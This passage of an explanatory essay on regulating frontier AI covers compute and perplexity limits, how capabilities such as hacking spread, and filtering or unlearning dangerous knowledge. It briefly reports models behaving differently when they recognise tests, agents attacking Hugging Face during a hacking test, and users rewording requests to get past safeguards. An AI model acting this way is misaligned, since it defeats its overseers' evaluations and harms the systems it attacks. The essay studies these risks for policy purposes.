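All three laws use compute to decide which models need attention. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26, operations. A developer can calculate this before training begins, so a regulator can apply the compute test before the model exists.

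The weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that it measures an input rather than a model's abilities. If engineers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. It would be just as dangerous but would no longer meet California's definition of a frontier model. A fixed threshold also catches large models that have no dangerous abilities.

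A rule could instead limit measured ability, for example by forbidding the release of any model that can break into a well-defended network. This would target the danger directly, and the FAA is making a similar change by replacing its speed limit with a noise limit. But tests of AI models may be less reliable than measurements of sonic booms, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Developers also have to train a model before they can test it, and by then the capability exists. Testing is also risky, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test at the time.

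### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure between the two. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model builds most of its general ability by learning to predict, so Pachocki expects better prediction to bring new abilities, even when nobody knows in advance which ones.

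Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the" and gives the next word, "mat", a probability of 1/2. It then gives the word after that, "and", a probability of 1/8. The probability of both together is 1/16. Perplexity turns this into an average for each word:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is 2, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

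OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR's Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes this as rare evidence from a closed lab that the first stage of training was still producing gains. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it, since newer models train more heavily on code.

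Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

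Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, made the broader case a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards in place before each step up. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Such restraint would be a series of pauses, each of which the companies would expect to end.

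### Objections to a perplexity limit

A practical problem emerged on the day of the announcement. Models predict tokens, not words, and each developer splits text into tokens differently. If one company splits the example phrase into two tokens and another into four, the same overall probability of 1/16 gives a perplexity of 4 for the first and 2 for the second. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for and that they had not yet made a specific proposal.

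Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out these drawbacks with figures.

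Kaplan first objects that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a combined scale of ability. GPT-4.5, the expensive model that OpenAI later withdrew, predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

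OpenAI's history supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved through reinforcement learning up to late 2025.

A limit would still have some effect. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models that predicted text equally well, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It could do less, because developers would put far more effort into the methods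 it didn't restrict.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily cheat by adjusting its training so that the model predicts text worse without becoming less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a company determined to sabotage its own score could do so easily.

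The third is that companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic trains models in thousands of practice environments at this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym were part of a test, not training, but they show how models can react to a broken task.

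Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, though the first two depend on tests that a model might recognise. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap compute, because under a limit on finished models researchers would keep discovering better methods, and a rival who stole them could end the pause suddenly.

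Perplexity is a very indirect measure of a single dangerous capability. A model's score is the same whether people use its coding skill to repair software or to attack it, and nobody can yet say how much hacking ability comes with a log-perplexity of 0.69. By contrast, the FAA can propose a limit on overpressure because overpressure measures the disturbance itself.

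## How fast does an AI capability spread once someone has it?

A law or an agreement binds only the countries and companies that accept it. If one developer holds back a dangerous capability, the effect depends largely on how soon the capability spreads to others, which is called diffusion. In 2026, one leading AI company matched another's restricted hacking model within weeks, and a model that anyone could download matched it within about seven months.

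Supersonic airliners barely spread. In 1965 French police arrested the head of the Paris office of Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline, with technical documents about Concorde. It is unclear how much such spying helped the Tu-144, the Soviet supersonic airliner, but a country needed more than drawings to run an airline service. It also needed factories, engine makers, suppliers of thousands of parts, regulators to certify the aircraft and foreign airports that would accept the noise. The Soviet Union had most of these, yet the Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. After the manufacturers destroyed Concorde's tooling, even Britain and France could not have built another without starting over.

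### How a capability gets out

Much of what a rival needs to know is public. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Keeping a method secret helps less than one might expect, because a finished product shows rivals what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how to train one. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published both its weights and an account of its training. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 standard tests, found that the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest around then. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.)

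A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so a company that sells the use of its model also gives others a way to imitate it. The company can block accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but an imitator can spread the questions over more accounts.

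The Decoder reported that the US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of distilling one of Anthropic's models. It also suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much worse than American models at writing exploits, the code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. This is plausible, because distillation can copy only what appears in the original model's answers, and that model's safeguards may block requests for exploits.

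When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without repeating the work of developing it. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

Thieves can achieve much the same result. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Training also normally leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, so a thief has several places to look. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online.

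People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest competitors. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Employees who leave can't legally take the code, but they remember which experiments failed, which can save a new employer months of expensive mistakes. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, which limits this route but makes each departure more important.

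### How quickly training gets cheaper

Even if nothing leaks, a given ability takes less compute to train each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If it falls r-fold a year, the number of months it takes to halve is:

m = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln r

If the compute needed halves every m months, it falls about a thousandfold in 10m months, because ten halvings divide it by 2^10, or 1,024. The middle row of the table uses a rate of 13, roughly the geometric mean of the two estimates, 3 and 60.

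| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months to halve (m) | Time for a thousandfold fall (10m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 | 6 years 4 months |
| 13-fold | 3.2 | 2 years 8 months |
| 60-fold | 2.0 | 1 year 8 months |

Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A developer with 100,000 chips could train it in 29 days. If the number of operations needed fell a thousandfold, 100 chips could do it in the same time. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the cost would fall from about $200 million to about $200,000, which a university department or a criminal gang could afford.

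The calculation leaves out several things that would slow diffusion. Researchers may use up the easiest savings before they reach ten halvings. Companies keep some of their methods secret, and some methods save compute only in very large training runs. A newcomer also has to pay for experiments and other research, which at OpenAI used far more compute than the final training runs.

But the calculation also leaves out falling chip prices and the possibility of downloading, stealing or distilling a model instead of training one from scratch, both of which would speed up diffusion. It therefore estimates when a small group could build the model independently, and many others will probably have the capability well before then.

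### How far behind are open models?

To measure the lag, researchers give open and closed models the same tests. They find the earlier closed model that an open one matches, then count the months between the two release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

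| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the following summer. The best open model in its July analysis was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against a company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations and they include no active defenders. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2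 was about four months behind in hacking, but put it six months behind in general ability.

The open models were cheaper too. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28.

The lag may be longer than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. A likely reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

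A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just made a big advance. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none.

There is less evidence about other dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that open models were also behind the frontier on simulated intelligence and weapons development tasks, but were often still capable enough to cause concern. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to anything else.

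### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

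OpenAI had kept the full model back for almost nine months, but others caught up sooner. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own version of the same size, using OpenAI's published description and about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The delay gave researchers some time to study how people might misuse such models and how to detect machine-written text. But GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the case is better evidence of how quickly others could copy a model than of whether delay prevents harm.

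### Face recognition

Large technology companies held back a face-search tool for much longer. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built technology that could identify people by their faces but had decided not to release it. Google said in 2018 that it would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. Amazon and Microsoft sold software for comparing faces, but none of the three offered a service that let customers photograph a stranger and search the web for a name.

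Clearview AI, a start-up founded in 2017, offered the kind of product that Facebook and Google had withheld. In January 2020, more than eight years after Schmidt's statement, The New York Times revealed that the company had collected more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites, and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service in the previous year. In the meantime, Facebook and Google had helped to spread the knowledge behind such products by publishing influential research on recognising faces with neural networks in 2014 and 2015.

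The large companies' restraint probably delayed the service, because few others had the skill and the photographs at the start. The delay ended when Clearview, a small company with less reputation to lose, collected the photographs itself. A lawsuit in Illinois then limited who could use the service. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States, though it could still serve police in other states.

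### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier frontier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Anthropic's own paper, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), explains that the company was especially worried that Mythos could turn software flaws into parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one.

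Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and AISI found the two models comparable. Willison (2026) pointed out in *30th April 2026* that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos in 16 days, so it must have been close to finishing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its announcement. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. Two companies that want better programming models can therefore reach the same dangerous capability without learning anything from each other, even if one of them withholds its model.

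On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had kept this class of model from the general public for nine weeks.

Within days the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply (quoted in Willison, 2026, *13th June 2026*). By 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The order covered only Anthropic's models, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable.

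It is harder to say when open models caught up with Mythos, because hacking involves several skills. *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was already in roughly the same range as Mythos in June on narrow tests of finding flaws. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and on AISI's broader tests GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before Mythos.

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find security flaws. When it announced the model on 14 August, it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

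In September, Anthropic said GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has a commercial interest in warning people about open models. Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, would be before Mythos.

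The clearest match was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. No open model had reached that level before. Moonshot published the weights in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after Mythos 5.

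| Withheld capability | Who held it back | First comparable alternative | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | OpenAI | A version by two recent graduates | 6 months |
| Searching the web for a stranger's face | Google and other large companies | Clearview AI | About 6 years to its founding, over 8 until the public knew |
| Mythos-class hacking | Anthropic | GPT-5.5, a closed model | 16 days |
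| Mythos-class hacking | Anthropic | Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model | About 7 months |

Face recognition was held back the longest, and it is the only one of these capabilities that several leading companies declined to offer. When a single company held a capability back, the delay lasted only until a competitor finished its own version. But three cases are too few to show that the number of companies holding back explains the difference. Improvements in neural networks after 2011 also made face search much easier to build, and AI companies now have far more money and compute than they had then.

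### What still slows diffusion

Open models have so far followed the frontier, and few organisations can train a frontier model. Barnett estimates that training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, although a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and they depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so this concentration could last for some time, and governments could use it to enforce limits on training.

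Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, concludes that not training a dangerous model would be far easier than containing one afterwards. Even if a developer deleted its model, it could not prove to a rival government that no copies were left. Hardware concentration therefore helps much more before a capability exists than it does to keep a finished model from spreading.

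The lags were also measured while the leading companies were still advancing. Followers learned from the leaders' publications, hired their former employees and could train on their models' answers. If the leading companies all stopped, followers would probably catch up with the last released models within a year, but might then progress more slowly without anyone to imitate. They wouldn't necessarily stop, because some training methods don't require a better model to copy. Z.ai, for example, improved GLM-5.3's hacking by having it practise in controlled environments.

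AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because network defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. A seven-month delay is useful to a software maker that can find its worst flaws in three months and get fixes to its users in another two, but much less useful to a hospital whose equipment is updated once a year.

Defenders can sometimes use an open model instead of waiting for a closed one. Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after safeguards stopped American models from helping, and it would have lost that help too if GLM-5.2 had been held back.

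Security fixes can also help attackers. The code of the Firefox web browser is public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If a defender finds a flaw early but takes weeks to distribute the fix, the fix may show attackers where to look.

That month also brought a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that this was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He noted reports that emergency response teams were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing flaws. He still expected the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

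## Can a dangerous AI capability be separated from useful ones?

Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, so a rule that takes an AI capability away from one side may take it from the other too. Supersonic flight posed no such problem. The American ban of 1973 applied only to civil aircraft flying faster than Mach 1 over the United States. Airlines kept flying their slower aircraft, and air forces kept their fighters. An airliner doesn't need to be capable of Mach 2 to cruise at Mach 0.85, so the ban didn't take away any other useful service.

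How well anyone can separate an AI model's dangerous abilities from its useful ones depends on how much knowledge and skill they share. That overlap varies a lot from one dangerous capability to another, so no single number divides the two groups.

### What harmful and useful work have in common

The overlap is very large in cyberattack. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, matches skills on the two sides:

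| Attackers need to | Defenders need to |
|---|---|
| Gather information about a target | Monitor threats and their own systems |
| Write and automate malicious software | Write and automate security tools |
| Use hacking tools for routine tasks | Run security tools and controls |
| Stay hidden during and after an attack | Detect intruders and respond |

Defensive and offensive security work also begin in the same way. Someone has to find a flaw and often has to show that it is real before a software maker will repair it. The work diverges only when an attacker turns the flaw into a working attack on somebody else's computer. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, treats analysing a flaw, demonstrating it and exploiting it as separate tasks, and scores each answer by how much of the remaining work it would save an attacker. A developer could use such a score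 to decide where a model should stop helping, but any cutoff would deny some defenders help they need.

Codebreaking similarly overlaps with mathematics. Cryptographers test an encryption method by trying to break it, and a model that can find new proofs in algebra or number theory will probably be good at breaking encryption too.

Automated AI research may be the hardest dangerous capability to separate from useful ones. It consists of writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results, which a bank's engineers also do when they build a fraud detection system. A developer could train a model to refuse to work on other AI models, but the most dangerous acceleration of AI research would probably happen inside the AI companies, which would have little reason to use a model that refused. A government that wanted to slow this work would have to restrict what the companies do, or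 how much compute they use for it, rather than what their models are able to do.

Biological weapons depend more on specialised knowledge. Some of that knowledge also has beneficial uses, because vaccine developers need to understand how viruses spread and cause disease. But a model with very little knowledge of virology could still satisfy nearly everyone who pays for help with programming, law or accounting.

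### Leaving material out of training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing it from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text.

The researchers trained one model on all the data. For the others, they searched the text for a list of technical terms. They kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set. The stronger filter discarded the rest. A weaker filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it passed documents with two or more terms to a small AI classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed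 for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. A model could beat random guessing on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the facts, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which a model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

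The more important test for open-weight models was whether someone could put the knowledge back. The researchers retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 updates to the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the knowledge throughout, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred updates.

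O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much for someone who already has the equipment and expertise. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since even the harmless datasets and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. More fundamentally, a filtered model can still use information somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. No combination of defences they tried withstood every attack.

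### What later experiments added

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so they could keep the rest of an article that had one bad paragraph. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The model trained with token filtering scored near chance on medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, but no worse on other subjects.

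The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. But the experiment separated medicine, its stand-in for a dangerous capability, only from neighbouring subjects. It did not separate good uses of medicine from bad ones, and a model without medical knowledge can't help a doctor any more than it can help a poisoner.

Filters also flag harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 per cent of the documents it was looking for, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were of that kind.

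Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of such errors. They reserved a small part of a model for the unwanted subject, steered what the model learned about it into that part during training, and then deleted that part. In a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of performance on other subjects. It slowed training on those other subjects by about 6 per cent. Restoring the deleted knowledge was about as hard as after strict filtering, and took seven times as much retraining text as after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

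Filtering has done less well in specialised biological models. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied a genome model whose developers had left out certain viruses, and found that the excluded knowledge came back quickly in some cases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a research review, describes filtering as promising but says the results may depend on how a developer does it. Companies often don't publish how much text they removed, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. The review also raises the question of whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces that passed the filter.

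None of these four experiments tried to remove hacking ability, and there is reason to expect that doing so would work less well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise scientific facts because a model learns them from a small share of its training text. Much of hacking is programming, which appears throughout that text, and no commercial developer would give up a model's ability to program.

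*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) gives some evidence that dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge in computer security than in biology. Its method marks hazardous sentences during training instead of deleting them, so that a model learns to treat them differently. In biology, ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. In computer security, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the field, because harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse legitimate questions.

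### Removing, refusing and vetting

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. This avoids training a new model, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, concludes that a common family of them mostly suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it. The knowledge can return after further training, even on unrelated text. Unlearning can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless tasks use the same vocabulary and patterns of reasoning, so changes meant for one also affect the other.

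Most users encounter a different safeguard, in which the model refuses a request or a separate program blocks it. This leaves the capability in place and screens each request. It is the closest AI equivalent of a ban on supersonic flight over land, but an aircraft's position is much easier to establish than a stranger's intentions. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own network, may send the same request as a criminal. Users have also repeatedly found ways to word requests that get around the safeguards, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether.

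Strict refusals harm defenders too, as Hugging Face found when American models would not help it investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

A developer can avoid some of these errors by checking who the user is. Anthropic did this when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version that would combine well with filtering. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. This would work because a filtered model can still use information supplied to it, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

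Vetting has its own drawbacks. A large bank can prove that it has a security team more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, though attackers may be just as interested in the volunteer's code. An approved user can also misuse the model or lose control of an account. Vetting works only while the developer keeps the model's weights private, and it offers little protection once an open-weight model is equally capable.

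Filtering is therefore the only one of these methods that might make a published model safer for long, but the evidence for it comes from fairly small models and mostly from biology. In hacking, codebreaking and AI research, developers probably can't separate the dangerous skills from the useful ones, but they can realistically restrict who uses a model or what it is used for, at least for a while.

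### The dispute over codebreaking

Much of the encryption that protects the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who finds a fast method can use it to read other people's secrets, but the discovery is also a strong reason to replace the encryption. Until others learn of the method, it is equally useful to an attacker and a defender.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this kind of mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

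On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer encryption methods use different mathematics, chosen to withstand quantum computers.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new American post-quantum standards. This is consistent with VandeHei's account, because a weakness can make a code easier to break without making it practical to break.

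The companies said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They said they were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause, and they defended the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

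They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser supported being careful about what researchers disclose but opposed slowing the research. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She also argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI labs.

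Both the companies and Goldwasser have an interest in the outcome. The companies want to keep improving their models' mathematics, and Goldwasser co-founded a firm that sells encryption products. Their main argument is still good. Pausing the research would not remove the weakness, and if a rival were about to find it anyway, the pause would only deprive defenders of a warning.

The case for a pause rests on the risk of theft. A mathematical argument may fill only a few pages, so it is even easier to copy than a model's weights, and a thief can't steal a result that nobody has produced. Replacing encryption is also slow, and it doesn't protect messages a spy agency has already recorded in the hope of reading them later. Once researchers know a weakness exists, each further step towards a practical attack may therefore help attackers more than defenders.

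Whether a pause would give everyone time to prepare depends largely on how far behind the rivals are. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. If followers needed about seven months to catch up, as open models did with Mythos-class hacking, some could match the companies' summer results in early 2027. That lag may not apply to mathematics, but it suggests that a pause of a few months would not be enough on its own.

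A reasonable compromise would be to look for weaknesses but not spend large amounts of compute turning them into working attacks. Security researchers handle software flaws in a similar way. This would restrict how models are used rather than what they are able to do, since the companies could keep training models that are good at mathematics.

### Is AI more like electricity or the Concorde?

Some opponents of an AI pause compare it to halting electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but many later ones depended on it. These opponents expect AI that can replace human labour to eventually drive most economic growth and invention, so they think stopping AI would stop most other progress too. A common reply is that businesses have barely begun to use existing models, and would keep finding new uses for them for years even if the models stopped improving.

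*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that people could have most of the benefits of AI without the most dangerous systems. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. Developers would instead build "Tool AI", which could be very capable but would lack that combination and stay under human control. Aguirre expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education.

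The Boeing 747 was this kind of substitute for the supersonic airliner, since it carried people across oceans for less money. Tool AI could be a similar substitute for general models on well-defined tasks, such as recognising images or predicting a protein's shape. It is less clear that it could replace a general model for customers who want one system to read a contract, fix a program and book a flight. The 747 was already in service when Congress cancelled the 2707, so airlines could see what they would fly instead. But for much of what general models do, the narrow alternative either doesn't exist yet or has lost customers to the general one.

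Narrow systems can also be dangerous. The genome model that Wei and colleagues studied does one kind of task, and a program that only found software flaws would still be useful to criminals. Aguirre's three properties mainly address AI that people can't control, and are less helpful against AI that does what a malicious person asks.

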